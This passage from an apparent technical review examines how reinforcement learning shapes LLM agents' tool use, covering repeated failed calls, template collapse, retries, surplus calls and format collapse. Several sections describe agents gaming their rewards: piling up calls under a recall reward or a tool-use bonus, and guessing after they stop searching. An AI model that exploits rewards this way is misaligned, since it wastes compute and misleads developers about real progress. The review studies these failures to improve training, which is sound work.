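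Blocking repeated calls cut repeats from 31% to 8% but left the success rate at 42%. Many failures had nothing to do with repetition, which helps to explain why success didn't improve. For example, 18% of the model's actions were ordinary prose where the harness expected a call, such as an announcement that it had cancelled a meeting. When instructed not to repeat calls, the model solved 14 tasks, compared with 10 under the standard harness, but with no clear reduction in repeats. Gumaan offers no firm explanation for this. With 24 tasks and a single small model, the success rates are weak evidence about which harness is best. The evidence about what causes repeats is stronger, because the probe and the free-running tasks both point to the context rather than to a failure to read errors.

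### What reinforcement learning adds

Models can get stuck in loops without reinforcement learning. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found another example while choosing models for their experiments in *Not Every User Says It All*. Llama-3.2-3B, which they had not trained, solved almost none of the customer-service tasks because it kept calling tools instead of talking to the user.

The main experiments trained Qwen3.5 models with GRPO to serve simulated customers. To imitate people who leave things out, each sentence in a customer's reply had a fixed chance, up to 40%, of being replaced with "[inaudible]". One benchmark, ToolWOZ, covers bookings for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions, and allows the agent at most 16 turns. After GRPO training at the 40% rate, about 70% of the agent's dialogues contained an exactly repeated tool call. Of those dialogues, 77–84% reached the turn limit,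 compared with 27–41% of the others. Dialogues with a repeated call scored 35–38, while the others scored 53–61.

Bao and colleagues attribute the repeats to a context that holds no record of the failure and a policy with low entropy. A low-entropy policy puts nearly all its probability on a single action, as models often do after reinforcement learning. If nothing in the context makes a different action more likely, sampling will rarely produce one.

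The low entropy is plausible, but I would put less weight on the missing record.

Gumaan's agents had the failure in their context and still repeated calls. Bao and colleagues' own method has the model write down its last three calls and their outcomes before every action, but exact repeats were no rarer with it. Bao and colleagues don't report how often the models repeated calls before GRPO, so we can't tell from the 70% how much of the repetition came from training.

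GRPO's uniform credit does give training a way to preserve repeats, because an attempt that succeeds after several bad calls reinforces those calls too.

Bao and colleagues' alternative, STAGPO, tries to credit each turn separately. Before each action, the agent writes a short summary of what the task needs, what is missing and what its recent calls returned. Training then compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation, and adds credit or blame according to how each attempt went from there, with more credit for quicker successes. In one worked example, an agent books a restaurant without knowing the day and eventually fails. GRPO alone would give the booking turn −1, and the comparison with two attempts that asked for the day first adds another −1.09.

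They also tested an SFT cold start. The examples were 33 of the model's own successful dialogues, with none from a stronger model, and they excluded dialogues that contained an exact repeat. Every success rate in this table comes from a model trained with GRPO, and each model faced the same rate of missing sentences in training and testing:

| Model and benchmark | Sentences removed | GRPO without cold start | GRPO with cold start |
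|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, ToolWOZ | none | 74.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, ToolWOZ | 40% | 72.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ToolWOZ | none | 85.5% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, ToolWOZ | 40% | 74.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, τ²-bench (retail service) | 40% | 24.0% | 39.6% |

The cold start hurt the smaller model on ToolWOZ with incomplete customers and helped it on τ²-bench. Most of the other differences are small enough to be noise. Even the drop from 72.0% to 62.5% comes from runs that varied, scoring 69%, 72% and 75% without the cold start and 56%, 62% and 70% with it.

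With STAGPO, the same cold start raised success on ToolWOZ from 67.1% to 76.8%. Bao and colleagues suggest that the cold start narrows what the model tries, and that plain GRPO then reinforces the repeated calls, while STAGPO ranks a turn that loops below one that makes progress. They didn't test this explanation directly. GRPO with the summary but without the comparison of turns reached only 60.1%, so the summary alone doesn't explain the improvement. These results are weak evidence about expert traces, because the model was imitating itself.

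### Repetitive reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also make the reasoning between actions repetitive. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and with PPO on a betting game, two grid puzzles and a simulated web shop. In the betting game, the models at first gave varied reasons for their choices, but later they repeated fixed phrases, and performance eventually collapsed. Wang and colleagues call this pattern the Echo Trap. They argue that training amplifies whatever shortcut was earning rewards, and the model then trains on more and more of its own repetitive output.

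The spread of rewards among attempts at the same task often dropped before training collapsed. In one PPO run on a grid puzzle, the spread fell sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Training on only the three quarters of tasks with the most varied rewards extended stable training on that puzzle from 100 steps to 140, and training on only the top half prevented a collapse during the run.

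Repetitive reasoning isn't always so easy to see. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a follow-up by much of the same group, found that a model can vary its wording while its reasoning ignores the task in front of it. They split the variety of the reasoning $Z$ into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Here $H(Z \mid X)$ is the variety among responses to the same input $X$, and $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on which input the model received. Developers usually monitor $H(Z \mid X)$, but in "template collapse" it stays high while $I(X;Z)$ falls. To detect this, Wang and colleagues take a piece of reasoning and check which input in the batch makes it most probable. If the reasoning has become a template, this check identifies the right input no more often than chance.

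Their explanation starts with the same loss of reward spread. When all attempts at a task earn similar rewards, the task contributes little to the update. The terms that keep the model close to its starting point and its output varied stay just as strong, and they act the same way on every input. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, dropping low-spread tasks from each update raised success on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% with PPO and from 12.1% to 21.1% with GRPO. It lowered success by 3 points on the other grid puzzle with GRPO.

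Neither RAGEN study counted repeated tool calls, so the connection to loops is an inference. If an agent's reasoning no longer depends on its input, a new error message won't change that reasoning much and probably won't change the next call. The follow-up also complicates Bao and colleagues' explanation, because an agent could get stuck this way without having low entropy.

### Retries that are worth making

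Repeating a failed call is sometimes correct. If `get_quote` times out because the supplier's server is busy, the arguments were fine and the agent should send the same call again.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested for this on 199 short tasks. The harness intercepted the model's first call and returned one of six errors, such as a timeout or a rate limit, then scored the model's next response. A correct call earned full credit, even if it was identical to the first. Four versions of Qwen2.5-3B show how training affected recovery (the last column is calculated from their reported averages):

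| Version | Reinforcement learning on tool use | Correct without a fault | Correct after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned starting model | No | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| SFT on tool-use examples | No | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| GRPO on clean tasks | Yes | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| GRPO on altered tasks | Yes | 64.3% | 41.2% |

The SFT version was about as accurate as the starting model when nothing failed, but it almost never recovered from a failure. This may be because clean examples contain no temporary failures, so imitating them gives the model no practice at retrying. GRPO on clean tasks did far less damage, but it didn't improve recovery either. The same was true of a smaller Qwen model and a Llama model, which both became more accurate on tasks without faults and slightly less accurate after a fault.

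The version trained with GRPO on clean tasks failed 808 times after a fault. In 53% of these failures it made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with a slightly changed argument. In the other 47% it made no call, and often told the user to try again later. So after a temporary fault, its usual error was to change the call or give up when it should have repeated the call unchanged.

These counts overstate the effect of the faults, though. The model got 36% of the tasks wrong even without a fault. At that rate, it would fail about 430 times over the six sets of 199, so many of the wrong calls may have been wrong from the start. Giving up can also be reasonable. One of the six errors was for invalid or expired credentials, which resending the call wouldn't usually fix outside a benchmark.

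For the last version in the table, Zhou and colleagues added typos, confusing tool names and misleading descriptions to the training tasks, but no failed calls. GRPO on these tasks still reduced the failures after a fault to 702. Failures without a call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. The model had become more likely to keep making calls after a fault, which helped when the call was right and wasted a step when it was wrong.

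Larger models had trouble too. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, fell from 70.9% to about 43% after a fault.

A rule against repeats therefore has to depend on the error. Gumaan's block would stop an agent from resending a valid `get_quote` call after a timeout, and the abstract description would mislead the agent, because it ends with the statement that the call "is not repeatable". For a timeout, a rate limit or a server error, the harness can allow a few identical retries with a pause between them. If the tool rejects an argument, the next call has to be different, so blocking an exact repeat makes sense. If the agent lacks permission, it should report the problem.

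An agent should take more care when it repeats a call that changes something. Requesting a price twice is harmless, but if an order to Birch times out, it may still have gone through, so the agent should check before sending another.

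## More calls than the task needs

An agent can make successful calls that the task doesn't need. Suppose the supplier agent must also place the order. In one attempt, it makes only the two calls it needs, a `get_quote` with all three names and then a `place_order` for Birch. In another, it requests the same quotes seven more times before placing the order. In both attempts, the agent buys the parts from Birch for 190 euros and no tool returns an error.

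Redundant calls are common. In *ET-Agent*, Chen, Dong and Dou (2026) used GPT-4o to look for them in the output of agents that use a search engine and a Python interpreter. It flagged redundant calls in about 52% of 4,970 attempts at knowledge questions and 31% of 4,620 attempts at mathematics problems.

### Equal credit for needless steps

A GRPO group might contain the two successful attempts and two failures, one with two calls and one with nine. In both failures, the agent misreads the quotes and places the order with Cedar. The advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO credits each attempt as a whole, so training reinforces the seven needless requests in the successful nine-call attempt as much as the order itself.

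The failed nine-call attempt pushes the other way, though. If needless calls are as common in failures as in successes, the two effects roughly cancel and the habit stays where it was. It grows if extra calls go along with success even slightly. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, give the condition under which a call pays:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{call}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no call}) > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,\Delta C$$

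Here $R$ is the reward for a correct answer, $\Delta C$ is the extra cost of calling, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that cost in the reward. With an outcome reward, $\lambda$ is zero, so any gain in accuracy justifies a call. If checking the quotes a second time prevents one mistake in ten thousand attempts, the policy with the highest expected reward always checks them twice.

GRPO doesn't remove unnecessary calls once the agent has mastered the task, because when every attempt in a group is correct, every advantage is zero, however many calls each attempt made. For 47% of the questions in the *ET-Agent* data, correct attempts differed in their number of calls, usually by one. Training therefore often fails to favor a shorter solution that the agent has already found.

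Zeng and colleagues tracked the number of calls while training Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning using an outcome reward. On problems from AIME, a hard American school competition, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 calls per problem to 6.8. That rise alone doesn't prove waste, since hard problems may need more computation. When they continued training with a small penalty for each call, the count fell to 2.8 and accuracy hardly changed, which is better evidence of waste.

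Outcome rewards don't always increase the number of tool calls. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a vision-language model rewarded only for correct answers stayed at about one call per question. Presumably its early calls didn't help it answer correctly often enough for training to reinforce making more of them.

Because the reward does not penalize needless calls, an agent can also learn to make them in response to an irrelevant feature of the prompt. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used GRPO to train agents on 500 factual questions, which suit web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which suit Python. In one run they put the meaningless tag "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]" in front of every factual question. When they then added the tag to school mathematics problems, the agent's search rate was 40.1%, compared with 0.9% without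 the tag.

Adding Python-related tags to the mathematics problems in the same way led to almost no stray Python calls on factual questions. Yang and colleagues connect this to competence, because during training the agent improved from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly improved at mathematics. The wording of the tag also mattered, since Python-related tags on the factual questions raised stray searches by at most 3.5 points.

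### What dividing by length does

The original GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, give the full objective. Without the limit on the size of an update, it is

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} \frac{A_i}{L_i} \sum_{t} w_{i,t}$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, $A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$, $L_i$ is the number of tokens that the model wrote in it, and $w_{i,t}$ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Say the model writes 200 tokens in a two-call attempt and 900 in a nine-call attempt. Each token then carries this much credit, before the division by $G$:

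| Attempt | Advantage | Per token, with division by length | Per token, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, two calls | +1 | +0.0050 | +1 |
| Correct, nine calls | +1 | +0.0011 | +1 |
| Wrong, two calls | −1 | −0.0050 | −1 |
| Wrong, nine calls | −1 | −0.0011 | −1 |

Dividing by length gives each token in the short correct attempt 4.5 times as much credit as each token in the long one. When both attempts are wrong, it penalises each token in the long one less. By this logic, an agent that mostly succeeds should drift towards shorter attempts, and one that mostly fails towards longer ones. Liu and colleagues predict the same pattern for the length of text.

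Several variants drop the division by response length. Dr. GRPO removes it along with the division by the standard deviation, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). This makes the update noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead, so tokens in long and short attempts have the same weight. GSPO, which compares the probabilities of whole responses rather than single tokens, keeps the division. Liu and colleagues' method, LUSPO, cancels it by multiplying each response's loss by its length.

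None of this prevents needless calls. Removing the division by length ends the lighter per-token penalty on long failures, but it also ends the larger per-token reward for short successes. Each token of the nine-call success now counts as much as a token of the two-call success, and the nine-call success has 4.5 times as many tokens.

The effect may also be small. Liu and colleagues think it matters little in GRPO, where the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance, but matters more in GSPO. Still, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that after GRPO training, a small Qwen3 model's wrong answers were longer than its right ones. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler training method also produced longer output when it learned from wrong answers as well as right ones. These studies measured text length, not tool calls, so applying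 their results to agents is an inference.

### Rewards that pay for calls

Some reward functions encourage extra calls by giving a bonus for tool use. Developers add the bonus because a model that never tries a tool can't learn to use it, but a useless call earns the same bonus as a useful one. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a bonus for successful tool use quickly made a vision-language agent more reliant on calls, but raising tool use to 100% brought only marginal gains in accuracy.

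*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) describes a similar bonus, +0.1 for a correct answer that includes a call. The agent called its tool more often both on questions that it couldn't solve alone, where a call could help, and on questions that it could already solve, where a call could only do harm.

Agents can keep making tool calls after training stops rewarding them. In the *Visual Reasoning* study, the first stage of training rewarded tool use and the second rewarded only correct answers, but the model still made three to five calls per question in the second stage. When the first stage rewarded any call in the attempt, useful or not, call rates were very high and many actions were redundant.

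A format reward has the same effect if the required format includes a tool call, because the model must then call a tool to get the reward.

The most extreme case comes from chemistry. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that need two to six dependent calls, 3.15 on average, and each question had a reference list of correct calls. In one run without prior SFT, the reward was recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made. After 100 steps of GRPO, the agent made 18.33 calls per question, about half of them to a tool it had already used. It found 98% of the reference tools, but in 97% of attempts it ran out of budget before answering.

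*ASTRA* (2026) reports the same outcome elsewhere. With a reward for recall alone, the number of turns exploded until training collapsed.

### One call per turn

Most agents make a call, read the result and then decide on the next call. This format encourages one call per turn even when the calls are independent. Dariani and colleagues' prompt requires the model to write exactly one call and wait for the result. One call per turn suits many chemistry questions, because an agent can't look up a compound's molecular weight by its identifier until an earlier call has returned the identifier.

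The agent can request the supplier quotes in any order. It can write three `get_quote` calls in one turn and let the harness run them in parallel, which reduces the number of turns but still makes three calls. It can also put all three names in one batched call, which reduces both turns and calls.

Each turn uses many input tokens because the model rereads its whole context. If the task and tool descriptions take up 4,000 tokens and every step adds 200, nine turns use 43,200 input tokens and two turns use 8,200.

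In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared agents that plan one call at a time with agents that write out a whole plan first. The whole-plan agents checked intermediate results only if a call failed, and then replanned the remaining steps. The agents answered about 2,000 questions using structured databases and 1,000 questions, many with several parts, using Wikipedia. Otani and colleagues tested four models both ways, with the same tools, the same ten examples and nearly the same prompt, and ran every configuration three times.

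The table shows results on GrailQA, one of the databases, and on the Wikipedia questions, which come from HotpotQA. Each cell gives the whole-plan agent's result first and the step-by-step agent's second. A repeated call uses the same tool and arguments as an earlier call.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Input tokens per question | Questions with a repeated call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, GrailQA | 72.5% / 72.6% | 14,534 / 29,142 | 0.7% / 1.1% |
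| GPT-5-mini, GrailQA | 80.4% / 78.2% | 11,224 / 25,665 | 0.3% / 3.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, GrailQA | 72.2% / 74.0% | 16,143 / 25,849 | 2.6% / 2.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, GrailQA | 84.5% / 69.1% | 14,493 / 51,923 | 1.9% / 29.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, HotpotQA | 57.2% / 60.4% | 22,017 / 31,737 | 0.6% / 0.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, HotpotQA | 60.5% / 59.3% | 29,062 / 51,442 | 6.3% / 39.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 51.7% / 61.5% | 23,911 / 33,917 | 1.5% / 0.4% |
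| Gemini-3-Flash, HotpotQA | 54.5% / 51.9% | 29,348 / 57,118 | 5.9% / 45.5% |

Accuracy was mostly about equal whether the models planned step by step or all at once, with large exceptions both ways. Planning step by step lowered Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy on GrailQA by 15 points and raised Qwen3's on HotpotQA by almost 10. It used more input tokens in every case, between 1.3 and 4.7 times as many across all the datasets. Planning everything at once reduced output tokens for GPT-5-mini but increased them for the other three models.

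Gemini-3-Flash had the high repetition rates, repeating a call on roughly 30–45% of questions when it planned step by step, compared with 1.9% and 5.9% when it planned the whole task first. GPT-5-mini also repeated calls on HotpotQA, but GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 rarely did with either kind of planning. Many of the repeats are identical retries after an error or an empty result, so they are more like the loops described earlier than like surplus calls that succeed. When Otani and colleagues limited the Wikipedia search to its top result, which made it fail more often, the step-by-step Gemini agent repeated a call on 66.9% of questions and the whole-plan agent on 13.9%.

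Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write a plan all the way to the goal makes a model reconsider its strategy, whereas a step-by-step agent only has to produce one more call. This is plausible, but they compared two ways of prompting finished models and did no training. Their results show that the format around a model can cause or prevent repetition, but not how much of the repetition comes from reinforcement learning.

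Otani and colleagues found that planning step by step gave agents no consistent advantage with long chains of dependent calls, many parallel branches, or tools that often failed, contrary to the common assumption that it helps with complicated tasks and unreliable tools. However, their questions were well defined. An agent that has to discover what a database contains before it can write a useful query can't plan every step in advance.

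### Charging for surplus calls

The obvious remedy is to penalize extra calls in the reward, and researchers have tried several ways to do this. The table shows the advantages that GRPO would compute for the supplier group above under some of these methods. The settings for ET-Agent are illustrative.

| Reward | Right, two calls | Right, nine calls | Wrong, two calls | Wrong, nine calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
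| Outcome only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Flat charge of 0.05 per call on right answers | +1.19 | +0.79 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| EAPO | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| ET-Agent, strong setting (σ = 0.5) | +1.71 | −0.29 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| ET-Agent, weak setting (σ = 0.1) | +1.31 | +0.63 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| Match with the reference calls (F1) | +1.61 | −0.49 | −0.04 | −1.08 |

Zeng and colleagues used a flat penalty: a right answer earns 1 minus 0.05 for each call, and a wrong answer earns −1. The penalty has a mild effect in groups with both right and wrong answers. But when every answer in a group is right, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by comes only from the penalty, so penalties of 0.05 and 0.5 produce the same advantages. Even a tiny penalty therefore has its full effect on easy questions, which is roughly what one would want.

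EAPO, by Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, makes the charge depend on difficulty explicitly. For each question the model makes 16 attempts, at least two of them without tools, to see whether it can manage alone. An attempt with $c_i$ calls gets an efficiency score

$$\varepsilon_i = e^{-\beta(c_i - c_{\min})}$$

where $c_{\min}$ is the fewest calls in any correct attempt and $\beta$, normally 1, sets the strength of the charge. The difficulty $d$ is the share of attempts that failed, and the original reward $R_i$ becomes

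$$\tilde{R}_i = \left[d + (1-d)\,\varepsilon_i\right] R_i$$

With seven surplus calls, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.001. A correct nine-call attempt then earns 0.13 if 14 of the 16 attempts were right and 0.88 if only two were. (The formula has an odd side effect. Badly formatted attempts start from a reward of −1, and surplus calls shrink that penalty too.)

Compared with plain GRPO, EAPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on mathematics from 60.2% to 63.5% and its score on multi-step knowledge questions from 46.8 to 51.6. Calls per knowledge question fell from 2.87 to 2.08, but calls per mathematics problem barely changed (0.96 with GRPO, 0.99 with EAPO). Removing EAPO's penalty on tool calls raised calls on HotpotQA from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered the score from 54.1 to 51.2, so the extra searches there did not help.

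EAPO was meant to teach agents when not to call tools, but it mostly failed on easy mathematics. Without tools, Qwen2.5-7B solves 90.2% of the school math problems in GSM8K. After EAPO training, it solved 92.0% but still made 1.01 tool calls per problem. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues produce their tool-free attempts by forbidding tools in the prompt, so the model may learn to do without tools only when told to.

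ET-Agent compares each attempt with the average of its group. The score for calls is

$$f_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\sigma (v_i - \bar{v})}}$$

where $v_i$ is the number of calls in the attempt, $\bar{v}$ is the group average and $\sigma$ sets the strictness. The reward for a correct answer is multiplied by $f_i$ and by a similar score for the length of the reasoning. Before this stage, the model learns from its own correct attempts, including versions in which it has rewritten a redundant step.

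The strong setting in the table is risky because it gives a correct but long attempt a negative advantage. Chen, Dong and Dou lower $\sigma$ from round to round for this reason. When they kept it fixed, the score on knowledge questions dropped from 51.5 to 33.9, but average correctness per call stayed at 46.0, so a developer tracking only efficiency would have missed the drop. The full method averaged 60.1 for correctness over six benchmarks, compared with 58.5 without the efficiency reward and 55.0 for the next best method, so most of its lead did not come from that reward.

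Dariani and colleagues repaired their recall reward by adding precision, the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference list. The combined score, F1, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{matching calls}}{\text{calls made} + \text{reference calls}}$$

Both successful supplier attempts score 1 under recall, but the nine-call attempt scores 4/11, or 0.36, under F1. When trained with three versions of the F1 reward, the chemistry agent averaged 3.06 to 3.16 calls per question, compared with 3.15 in the reference lists, and always finished. F1 also kept training stable in *ASTRA*, while a reward for precision alone discouraged calls and sharply reduced the number of turns.

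In the table, the efficient attempt that orders from the wrong supplier gets a higher F1 reward than the long attempt that orders from the right one, because F1 depends only on the calls. F1 also needs a reference list of calls, and it counts a valid alternative route as a mistake.

The chemistry study also compared training with and without imitation. Recall divided by precision gives the number of calls per reference call, which was 2.3 for Llama-3.1-8B before training. SFT on the reference chains reduced it to 1.0. GRPO with the F1 reward and no SFT did the same, so removing the surplus calls did not require imitation. SFT worked here because the reference chains were short; longer expert traces would have taught the model to make more calls. SFT did better on final answers, with 69.5% correct against 62.5% for GRPO. The SFT examples ended in full answers, whereas the F1 reward did not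 take the answer into account.

A different approach is to judge each call separately. Yang and colleagues used a small model, GPT-5 Nano, to classify each call as necessary or unnecessary, and took 0.5 off the reward for each unnecessary one. In the run with the "WEB_INDEX" tag, searches on tagged school mathematics problems fell from 40.1% to 0.2%, and accuracy on those problems rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

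Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, trained a dedicated judge, a 3-billion-parameter model that learned from 10,000 traces labelled by DeepSeek-R1. A call scores 1 only if it is both necessary and well made:

$$s = s_{\text{necessity}} \times s_{\text{quality}}$$

When the judge scored only the quality of calls, the agent made too many. Scoring only necessity led to fewer but worse calls. When Ma and colleagues compared all the call scores in a group with one another, the agent learned to avoid calls. It worked better to compare only scores for calls at the same position, such as first calls with first calls.

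The gains were steady but small. For search agents trained with GRPO, average accuracy rose from 42.3% to 43.5% with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 46.9% to 48.6% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

### Do penalties suppress useful calls?

A penalty on calls might stop an agent from exploring tools it hasn't yet learned to use. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to uniform penalties and designed EAPO to avoid the problem. When the model nearly always fails a question, $d$ is close to 1 and the penalty for extra calls is almost zero. Runs with different values of $\beta$ looked alike for about the first 25 training steps, when the model was still often wrong. Later, a moderate penalty helped, but a very large one reduced accuracy.

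Their experiments don't show that the difficulty term is necessary, because they never ran a uniform penalty for comparison. The nearest thing to one is Zeng and colleagues' flat charge, and it did surprisingly little harm to their 7-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Accuracy, outcome reward | Accuracy, flat charge | Calls, outcome reward | Calls, flat charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3% | 92.4% | 2.2 | 0.3 |
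| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 35.8% | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 24.2% | 8.6 | 2.5 |

Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the drop on the 2024 test amounts to little more than one problem. On GSM8K, the model trained with the flat penalty learned not to call its tool, while a model of the same size trained with EAPO did not. The two studies used different tools and training data, so the comparison isn't a fair one, but it does weaken the case against simple penalties.

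However, it helped that Zeng and colleagues added the penalty for tool calls to a model that had already learned to use its tool, and that they applied it only to right answers. If the penalty also applied to wrong answers, then in a group where every attempt failed, the attempt with the fewest calls would get the highest advantage, and the agent would learn to give up quickly on hard questions.

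For a similar reason, it makes sense to teach an agent to write valid calls before penalizing it for making them. An agent that writes a valid call only 30% of the time already does better by guessing a supplier than by asking for quotes, and a penalty widens the gap. EAPO starts from SFT on 10,000 examples. Without that stage, its score on HotpotQA fell from 54.1 to 32.7, while the number of calls barely changed (1.99 and 2.03). In that experiment, the penalty reduced the number of calls, while SFT made them more useful.

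### Calls that are worth their cost

The value of a tool call depends on how likely the agent is to succeed without it. Zeng and colleagues sorted GSM8K problems by whether a model could usually solve them without tools. With tools, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 98.0% to 86.5% on the problems it could usually solve and rose from 11.9% to 62.9% on the others. Part of both changes is regression to the mean, because the same tool-free scores were used to sort the problems. A second test used 1,024 tool-free attempts per problem, which left little room for luck, and found that tools hurt Qwen3-8B on problems it could solve alone about 80% of the time or more.

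Agents also stop too early. Chen, Dong and Dou added a hint encouraging the agent to continue at the end of wrong attempts, and many of these attempts then became correct. Of the corrected attempts, 59% needed only one more call.

Checks are hard to judge because they usually don't change the outcome. Suppose there is a 2% chance that Birch has raised its price since the first quote, and that ordering anyway would then cost 10 euros too much on average. Asking again before ordering saves 20 cents on average, which is more than most calls cost. Yet Yang and colleagues' judge would probably mark this call as unnecessary, since it counts a call as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without it. An F1 reward would also give the agent a lower precision score for the call unless the reference list included it. A developer who wants an agent to check its work has to design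 the reward so that it doesn't penalize these checks.

Deciding how much to penalize tool calls is even harder for long research tasks. An agent searching for evidence can't know beforehand which searches will find something, and a search that finds nothing may still rule out a wrong answer. For such tasks, a penalty based on each call's actual monetary cost and waiting time is easier to justify than a target number of calls.

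## How tool use breaks down during reinforcement learning

An agent that makes needless calls or invents a quote may still be learning its task. But sometimes the training run breaks down, and the model ends up using its tools worse than before, or not at all. The supplier agent might stop calling `get_quote` and just name a supplier. Or it might keep trying to call the tool, but its calls become more and more malformed until the harness can't run any of them.

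### Answering without calling

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They mainly wanted to teach agents to predict how their plans will turn out, but they also tried GRPO without any SFT first. They did this with two versions of the model, one of which had extra practice at prediction. The scores are average percentages of correct answers over seven sets of questions:

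| Training | Standard version | Version with prediction practice |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.2 | 39.9 |
| GRPO only | 23.3 | 23.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.1 | 45.2 |

Late in training, the agent without SFT stopped searching and answered in its first turn. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing can get more reward than searching if the agent often makes mistakes in its searches. The agent still answered nearly a quarter of the questions correctly from memory, so a developer who watched only the reward might mistake this breakdown for slow learning.

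Zhang and colleagues subtracted 0.01 from the reward for an invalid action, which may have made the decline worse. Suppose five attempts at a question all fail, four with a wrong guess and one with a malformed search. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and −0.01. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, each guess gets an advantage of +0.5 and the malformed search gets −2. Even a small penalty can therefore teach an agent not to try searching, though nobody tested whether this contributed to the decline.

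Earlier training on tool use wasn't enough to keep the agent searching during reinforcement learning. Both versions of the model had already trained on about 200 billion tokens of agent traces, including some 60 billion from research tasks. The version that kept searching had also gone through an SFT stage with only about 4,000 search traces. The other version probably lacked a reliable routine for this particular tool, rather than general familiarity with tools.

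Zhang and colleagues give no score from before these stages, so we can't tell how much GRPO lowered the agent's score. But the agent trained with GRPO alone scored about 15 points lower than one trained only by imitation.

Agents that work with images and video may have the same problem. Three papers describe preliminary runs without SFT in which tool calls became steadily rarer: *Video-STAR* (Yuan, Qu and colleagues, 2025), on recognising actions in video; *ImagineAgent* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), on how people interact with objects in images; and *VepAgent* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), on predicting the next event in a video. These amount to one report, because the papers share a lead author, Zhenlong Yuan, and describe the decline in almost the same paragraph. None of them gives call rates. They suggest that what the tools return looks unlike the model's pre-training data,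 but they don't test this.

Skipping SFT doesn't always make an agent stop using its tools. The chemistry agent described earlier kept calling them after training with GRPO alone, because its reward scored the calls themselves.

### When calls lose their format

In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the other kind of breakdown, in which the tool calls themselves get worse. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B (with its thinking mode off), on 300 questions from BFCL-V3. In this benchmark, an agent uses several tools to handle a series of requests, such as booking a flight and then posting about it. One hundred questions were ordinary, 100 lacked a tool the agent needed, and 100 lacked a piece of information. An attempt earned 1 if the whole conversation went right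 and 0 otherwise.

The decay involves control tokens, the special tokens that mark where a call or a turn begins and ends. Hao and colleagues sorted the models' outputs into four states:

| State | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Healthy tool call | A complete, valid call between its opening and closing markers |
| Healthy response | Ordinary text that ends properly and contains no call markers |
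| Polluted text | Text or a call with stray, missing or misplaced markers |
| Collapsed | Almost nothing except markers, such as the start of a call followed at once by the end of the turn |

Early in GRPO training, the Qwen2.5 model kept its tool calls separate from its ordinary replies. Then fragments of tool-call markers began to appear in the replies. Eventually, its output consisted mostly of empty calls that ended as soon as they began. Hao and colleagues conclude that training had raised the probability of certain control tokens far too much.

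An empty call completes no task, and the paper doesn't explain why an outcome reward would favour these tokens. One possible reason is that two thirds of the training questions include a point where the agent should not call a tool, so a successful attempt sometimes involves ending a turn without a real call.

Whatever starts the collapse, it's hard to reverse. Once every attempt in a group consists of empty calls, the group gives GRPO no training signal. Many recipes include a KL divergence penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, but here its weight was only 0.0001, so it would have done little to pull the model back.

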